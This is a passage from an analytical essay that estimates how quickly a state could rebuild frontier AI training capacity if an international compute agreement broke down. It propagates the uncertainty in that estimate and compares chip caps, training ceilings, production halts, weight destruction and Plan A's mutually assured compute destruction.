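| Share moved | 60 percent | 25 percent | 5 percent |
| Utilisation | 45 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent |
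| Final run (FLOP) | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Development multiplier | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Computing by the formula | 1 hour | 3 days | 36 weeks |
| Computing with the minimum applied | About 1 week | 1 to 4 weeks | 36 weeks |
| Fixed delay | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Total | About 5 weeks | 9 to 12 weeks | 62 weeks |

In the low case, the party has far more chips than it can use, so the length of the training run and the fixed delay determine the total. The one hour calculated for this case has no physical meaning.

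A range of 5 to 62 weeks is too wide to be very useful, and it exaggerates the uncertainty, because the computing time would reach either extreme only if five separate estimates were all wrong in the same direction. Combining the errors properly shows how unlikely that is.

### Combining the errors

The calculation multiplies and divides its inputs, so each error is easiest to describe as a factor. A 90 percent factor of 3 means a 90 percent chance that the true value lies between one third and three times the estimate.

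The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so learning that one estimate is too high gives no information about the others. It also assumes that each error is lognormal, which means that an estimate is as likely to be half the true value as twice it, and that the likelihood of larger errors falls off as in a bell curve.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to add the errors up. But independent errors partly cancel, so adding them directly would overstate the result. The usual method is to square the logarithms, add the squares, take the square root and then reverse the logarithm:

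Combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)² + (ln c)² + …))

Here a, b, c and so on are the factors for the separate inputs. The squared logarithm measures how much each input adds to the total variance, the standard measure of spread. The factors below are illustrative:

| Input | 90 percent factor | Logarithm | Squared | Part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 3 percent |
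| Reallocatable share | 3 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 23 percent |
| Utilisation | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 3 percent |
| Final run | 5 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 49 percent |
| Development multiplier | 3 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 23 percent |
| Total | | | 5.33 | |

The square root of 5.33 is 2.31, and exp(2.31) is about 10, so the computing time is uncertain by a factor of about 10 in either direction. If all five inputs were off by their full factors in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of about 100, but this is extremely unlikely if the errors are independent.

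Some of the factors have better support than others. The factor for the stock matches the intervals Epoch AI gives for most of its chip estimates. The factor of 5 for the final run comes from Epoch AI's test of estimates based on benchmark scores, where the 90 percent range of errors was a factor of 1.1 to 5.0. The factor for utilisation covers 20 to 45 percent. The two factors of 3 are judgements.

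The factor of 5 for the final run may be too large here, because the range of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP extends only about 3.2 times either side of its middle value. Using 3.2 would lower the combined factor to about 7.5, and the final run would account for a third of the variance. The share and the multiplier would then matter almost as much as the final run.

In the reference case, computing takes 3.5 weeks, but the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range from about two and a half days to 35 weeks. Adding the 8-week delay brings the total to roughly 8 to 43 weeks, or 9 to 43 after accounting for the minimum length of a run. The total could be far above the central estimate of 11.5 weeks but only slightly below it, because the delay remains however fast the computing is. There is about a 28 percent chance that computing takes longer than the delay.

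With the middle estimates for the end of 2026, the same factor gives at most about five weeks of computing, for a total of 9 to 13 weeks. The chance that computing takes longer than the fixed delay falls to about 2 percent. The delay could be anywhere from 4 to 26 weeks, so it becomes the main source of uncertainty in the total. For China in the reference case, by contrast, computing has about an 85 percent chance of taking longer than the delay.

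The squared terms also show which research would help most. Knowing the installed stock exactly would reduce the combined factor only from 10.1 to 9.7, while knowing the size of the final run exactly would reduce it to 5.2. If developers published the amount of computation they used for the final run and for development, and we also knew a former developer's savings, the factor would be about 3.5.

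### When errors are related

Some of these errors are probably correlated. For each correlated pair, the sum of squares gains another term, 2 × r × ln a × ln b, where r is the correlation between the two errors. It ranges from −1, when the errors always offset each other as much as possible, to 1, when they always reinforce each other.

The correlation between the size of the final run and the development multiplier matters most, and it could be negative or positive. Estimates of the multiplier divide by the size of the final run, so overestimating the run makes the multiplier too low, and their product may still be about right. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the combined factor from 10 to 6.6. But larger models may need more preparation for each unit of final training, because more can go wrong. A correlation of +0.5 would raise the factor to about 14.

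The stock and the share are also correlated. Part of the evidence for the 25 percent share is the number of chips that leading developers use, divided by the world's working stock. If the stock estimate is too high, the share will be too low, but the number of chips moved will still be correct. At a correlation of −0.5, the combined factor is about 9, so this correlation matters little.

A shared source can also hide an error. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chips and of the world total rely on the same mix of Nvidia sales. If that mix contains too many fast chips, both figures are too high, including the number of chips available for a rebuild, even though their ratio could look right.

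Errors within the stock estimate can also cancel out. Epoch AI suggests that its count of Nvidia's Hopper chips was too high and its count of Blackwell chips too low partly because its model may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation.

When researchers estimate the compute of a final training run from its hardware, they multiply by an assumed utilisation, and the rebuild formula then divides by utilisation again. If both steps use the same figure for the same kind of chip, any error in it cancels out. Working in chip-hours throughout would be simpler. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, so 4 million H100s working equally well would need 7.7 hours for the same amount of work, ignoring the minimum length of a run. A developer that published its chip-hours would remove the errors that come from estimating utilisation and the final run's compute.

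For more complicated relations, researchers can run a simulation with repeated random draws, as Epoch AI did for developers' chips, and draw related inputs together. The simulation could also include the fixed delay and the minimum length of a run, which do not fit the method of squares. It could also exclude impossible values, since with the factors above, about 2 percent of draws would have the party moving more chips than it has, and about 1 percent would have a development multiplier below 1.

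## How agreed limits change the estimate

Most of the limits that governments could write into an agreement would barely change the reference estimate of 11.5 weeks. That estimate assumes that a party moves 4 million H100e to training, needs 5 × 10^27 FLOP and has a fixed delay of 8 weeks. The totals below are new estimates that use the same assumptions.

| Limit | What it changes in the formula | Reconstitution time |
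|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training FLOP | Nothing directly | 11.5 weeks |
| Halt to chip production | Growth of the stock | 11.5 weeks at first |
| Ban on efficiency research | How fast the computation needed falls | 11.5 weeks at first |
| Rule that chips may only do inference | The share, while the party obeys | 11.5 weeks |
| Removal of fast links between racks | The fixed delay | 20.5 weeks |
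| Cap of 270,000 H100e | The stock | About 60 weeks |
| Destruction of weights | The starting point | 11.5 weeks instead of about an hour |

The figure for fast links assumes that an operator needs 12 weeks instead of 3 to switch its sites to training, because it has to replace much of the network. To add the same nine weeks, a cap on chips would have to remove 72 percent of the 4 million H100e.

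### Ceilings on training runs

A ceiling on training FLOP applies only while the agreement lasts, and it doesn't remove any chips. The same is true of the limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed. As Kaplan describes it, companies would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

A long-lasting ceiling could still slow a rebuild, because engineers would lose practice. If the fixed delay is 26 weeks, the high estimate, the reference case takes 29.5 weeks. But over the same years, companies would add chips and researchers would find more efficient methods. If the chip stock grows 2.5-fold and the computation needed falls threefold in one year, the 3.5 weeks of computing shrink to about half a week. That is less than the minimum length of a training run, so more chips would no longer help.

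A fixed ceiling also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Suppose a model at the late-2026 level needs 10^27 FLOP today. If that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, developers could train the model under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP after a little over six years. If a research ban slowed the fall to a factor of 1.5 each year, they would need about 17 years.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a ceiling that the parties raise once they meet an agreed condition. To keep the reconstitution time constant, they would instead have to lower it every year.

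### Caps on chips

In the reference case, computing would take a year if a party could move only about 270,000 H100e to training (13.9 million chip-weeks ÷ 52 weeks). That is 1.7 percent of the chips working worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent of them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Negotiators could set the cap higher if they trusted each party to leave most of its chips with customers. If a party used only 25 percent of its chips, the computing would also take a year with a total of 1.07 million H100e. But a party with so few chips could use all of them and finish computing in 13 weeks. It is safer to assume that a party could use its whole permitted stock.

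A cap this low would shut down most of the commercial AI services that a training limit is meant to leave running. One way to keep them would be to give customers chips that cannot train models. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* mentions specialised chips with a model's weights built into the hardware, which could run only that model. Using them would permanently lower the share of chips that a party could move to training. But manufacturers would first have to produce them in large numbers, and offering a different model would require replacing them.

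The cap also depends on the size of the final run. With the middle estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a cap of about 80,000 H100e corresponds to a year of computing.

An equal cap would remove a much larger share of the United States' chips than of China's. In the reference case, the United States could move 2.9 million H100e and China 400,000, so a cap of 270,000 each would remove about 91 percent of the movable American chips and a third of the Chinese ones. If both countries instead gave up nine-tenths of their movable chips, the computing for a rebuild would take the United States 48 weeks and China almost seven years. China would therefore have good reason to argue for equal numbers, and the United States for equal percentages.

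### How quickly a cap would have to fall

The table shows how many H100e would still need a year of computing to reach the late-2026 level as algorithms improve, using the same three annual factors as before.

| Annual factor | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 270,000 | 180,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
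| 10 | 270,000 | 27,000 | 2,700 | 270 |

The historical factor of 3 may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale to compare models. Its estimates of improvements in algorithmic efficiency are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them.

A cap that falls to 30,000 H100e in two years would be very hard to negotiate, since each party would have to keep giving up working chips. A successful research ban would allow four times as many chips after two years and make the cap less sensitive to mistakes about the rate of progress.

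Tightening the cap adds less and less delay if research resumes when the agreement fails. With the cap halved to about 133,000 H100e, the computing would take two years if methods did not improve. If methods improve threefold each year, the party could wait about nine months for better ones, compute for 11 months, and finish after about 20 months instead of 24.

### Halting chip production

Halting chip production stops the stock from growing but leaves every existing chip in place. The next table gives computing times for the reference case, without the 8-week delay. Times under about a week are not achievable in practice.

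| Limit | Weeks at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling only, with the stock growing 2.5-fold a year | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Production halted | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Production halted and efficiency research slowed | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Movable chips capped at 270,000 H100e | 52 | 17 | 6 |
| Same cap, with efficiency research slowed | 52 | 35 | 23 |

"Slowed" means an annual factor of 1.5 instead of 3. The first three rows differ by only a few weeks at any date, less than the uncertainty in the fixed delay. Halting chip production would matter more for a country with fewer chips. In the reference case, China would need 35 weeks of computing. After a year, that would fall to about 12 weeks if production were halted, and to less than 5 if China's chip stock kept growing.

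Old chips eventually fail, so a long halt would also shrink the stock. If chips last three years and their ages are evenly spread, a third of the original stock drops out each year. In the first year, that loss would roughly cancel an annual factor of 1.5, but not a factor of 3. Owners could run their chips for longer if no replacements were available.

### Rules on how companies use their chips

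A rule that confines chips to inference lowers the share used for training to zero, but only while a party obeys it. After that, the share again depends on how willing the party is to take chips away from customers.

A less strict agreement would limit research without ending it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log and classify all their computing and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. The company keeps all its chips, so it could more than triple its computing for capabilities research by returning to the original allocation.

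This type of limit would probably leave a shorter fixed delay than a complete ban on training, because some sites would still be running training jobs and engineers would stay in practice. If the delay is four weeks, the low estimate, the reference case would take 7.5 weeks.

Measurement errors would also be large compared with a strict cap. Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. For the chips that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, a 6 percent error is about 370,000 H100e, more than the 270,000 that would give one party a year of computing. Such disclosures could still show other governments when a company had openly changed course.

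### Destroying weights and capping chips together

Destroying weights changes the starting point but none of the terms in the formula. A cap on chips delays the return to the old level only if the party has destroyed its weights.

| | Weights kept | Weights destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million H100e to move | About an hour | 11.5 weeks |
| 270,000 H100e to move | About an hour | About 60 weeks |

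A long delay requires both capping chips and destroying model weights, just as delaying Iran's nuclear program required limits on both its centrifuges and its uranium stockpile. Chip caps alone would still have some value because they would slow progress beyond the level already reached.

### The 16-chip threshold

The 2025 draft agreement would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A reader who commented on the draft online thought this was too strict. The reader took a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and assumed that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at 50 percent utilisation:

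5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

The reader argued that an agreement needed to hold such a cluster back by only about 50 years. That would permit 64 chips, allowing for algorithms ten times better than today's.

The drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the target. Their ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the run in the reader's example. They also suggested using the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves the times to about 990 and 25 years. Another reply was that 16 chips do not have enough memory for a frontier training run. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes, while training a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes.

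The tenfold allowance for better algorithms is the weakest part of the reader's calculation. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, they become ten times better in about two years, and the 1,980 years of computing would fall to less than one after seven years. At a factor of 1.5 a year, that fall would take about 19 years. Quadrupling the number of chips would shorten this protection by only about 15 months at the faster rate. The research ban therefore matters much more than the choice between 16 and 64 chips.

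These figures describe a cluster of only 16 H100e. A state that openly left the agreement could reclaim the chips inside the monitored sites. On the reader's assumptions, four million H100e, 250,000 times as many, would do the same work in about three days instead of 1,980 years. The real time would be longer because a training run has a minimum length.

A state can also direct work that companies would otherwise do separately. Berg and Ho (2025) concluded in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that an American national project could bring the growth of training computation forward by two years.

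### If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that most of its Claude models that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, backslashN argued that this was bad news for most agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on which capabilities are dangerous. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that frontier models need less computation than people thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. Secret projects would then be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, and the pause could not last as long.

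The formula shows which limits the disclosure would affect. If the final run takes 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27, 27,000 H100e could finish the computing in a year, instead of 270,000. If the compute needed then falls by a factor of 3 each year, 3,000 would be enough after two years. A cap of 270,000 H100e, set so that the larger run would take a year, would let the smaller run finish in about five weeks.

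For a state that reclaims its whole stock, the reference case would fall only from 11.5 weeks to about 9, because the fixed delay and the minimum length of a run would make up nearly all of the remaining time. The criticism is therefore strong against agreements that rely on small stocks of chips, but it adds little to the case against an agreement that already leaves millions of chips in service.

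The lower figure may not apply to every developer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A party without its methods might need several times as much computation. McCandlish also said that rules should consider what models can do and how quickly AI speeds up research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

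### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release in July 2026 and quoted its call for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries. The group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

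In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments jointly take control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together. During the pause in the mid-2030s, researchers use the best permitted models to study how to make more capable AI safe.

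Unlike a halt to production, Plan A lets the stock of chips grow. It restricts dangerous new algorithms and relies on more chips for progress, because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He argues that if the agreement broke down, the extra chips would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI at an accelerating rate.

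The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times as fast, shortening a one-year process to two weeks. A 10,000-fold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, shortening the same process to perhaps a day.

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time regardless of computing power. More chips do not shorten an experiment that has to run for a week, for example. If such steps take up 8 of the 52 weeks and the work in the other 44 goes 25 times as fast, the total is about 10 weeks, compared with about two if all the work sped up that much. Very capable AI might find ways around some of the waiting, but it would first have to test them.

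Growth in the chip stock would matter much less for regaining the late-2026 level. A stock a hundred times larger than in the reference case would cut the calculated computing time to about six hours, but the 8-week delay and the minimum length of a run would remain. Davidson is mainly concerned with what happens after a party regains the old level.

### Destroying chips when an agreement fails

Plan A includes a limit that would take effect only if the agreement failed. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side would destroy its data centres as it withdrew from the agreement, or the other side would destroy them. Chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

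Each country would keep a reserve of chips that survives the breakdown of the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests a smaller and less dangerous total, split between the two countries in roughly the same ratio as before the agreement. The size of the reserve would then determine the computing time. With a reserve of 270,000 H100e, the United States would need a year of computing in the reference case. At Davidson's ratio of ten to one, China would have 27,000 H100e and need ten years. If the American reserve were as large as the country's stock at the end of 2025, its computing time would go back to about 13 weeks.

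Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the destruction. They would have to detect a violation and respond within days, while the violator might already have copied its weights elsewhere. They would also have to accept enormous economic losses, because factories and robots could otherwise replace the chips quickly. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the data centres of both countries or keep its own and join the race. Davidson worries that a later government might choose to race.

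Davidson therefore leans towards halting hardware growth first and making progress through better software, because governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but destroying chips they had already built would be politically difficult. But better software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall. *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of open questions, acknowledges that a version of the plan based mainly on limiting computing power would be easier to enforce.

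The agreements in these plans could well break down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate of about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken in its first ten years. It puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement at around 20 percent. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives about a 10 percent chance of a narrower outcome, in which a secret project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040.

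Undeclared chips also make any cap less certain. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be 240,000 H100e. Under a cap of 270,000 H100e, one party would need 52 weeks of computing, but only 27 if it also had all the untraced chips. No one can know in advance who would hold these chips, so an estimate based on declared chips should include a margin for them.

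### Does a short rebuild time make an agreement more stable?

A short reconstitution time could discourage cheating, because the other side could respond quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this argument for agreements in which either side can abandon the limits as soon as it detects a violation, so that the first to break the agreement gains less. If the other side first has to disable restrictions on its own chips, the violator has more time to build a lead.

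Davidson takes the opposite view. If one project could reach superintelligence within a week, a rival might respond too late. Each side would know this and might be tempted to move first out of fear of the other.

We can compare these views by calculating the lead that the first mover gains:

Lead = response delay + responder's reconstitution time − first mover's reconstitution time

The response delay is the time the other side takes to notice the violation and decide to resume training. The table assumes four weeks, about as long as Heinonen expected the IAEA to need for an open violation by Iran. It uses the midpoints of the ranges for late 2026.

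| Case | If the United States moves first | If China moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case (13 and 43 weeks) | United States leads by 34 weeks | United States leads by 26 weeks |
| Late 2026, run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP (10.5 and 14.5 weeks) | United States leads by 8 weeks | Both finish together |
| Equal cap of 270,000 H100e (60 weeks each) | United States leads by 4 weeks | China leads by 4 weeks |

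The lead depends more on the difference between the two countries' reconstitution times than on how short those times are. In the reference case, China would gain nothing by moving first, because the United States could still finish half a year earlier. But China could not answer an American violation by rebuilding. A short American reconstitution time therefore deters China from breaking the agreement without assuring it that the United States will comply.

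If all parties need the same time to rebuild, the first mover's lead equals the response delay, whether a rebuild takes 10 weeks or 60. But a longer rebuild leaves more time for negotiation, sanctions or other pressure before anyone regains the old level. After a four-week response delay, 56 weeks remain under the equal cap, compared with 7.5 weeks in the reference case for the whole stock. If confirming a concealed violation took three months, as it might have in Iran, a party with the 11.5-week rebuild would have its model before the violation was confirmed.

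Whether a lead of a few weeks matters depends on how fast AI progresses after the rebuild. If further progress takes months or years, the other side can catch up, and its ability to do so is a deterrent. If Davidson is right that a week could be decisive, even a four-week response delay is too long, and the agreement needs to set its limits further below what is dangerous.

The balance would also change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that can monitor each other, advance secretly and respond to violations. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, the countries have less time to respond, and in one example cooperation can last only through month 18.9. That date depends on the example's assumptions, but the shrinking response time gives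 the parties a reason to limit growth in the chip stock from the start, even if they leave existing chips alone.
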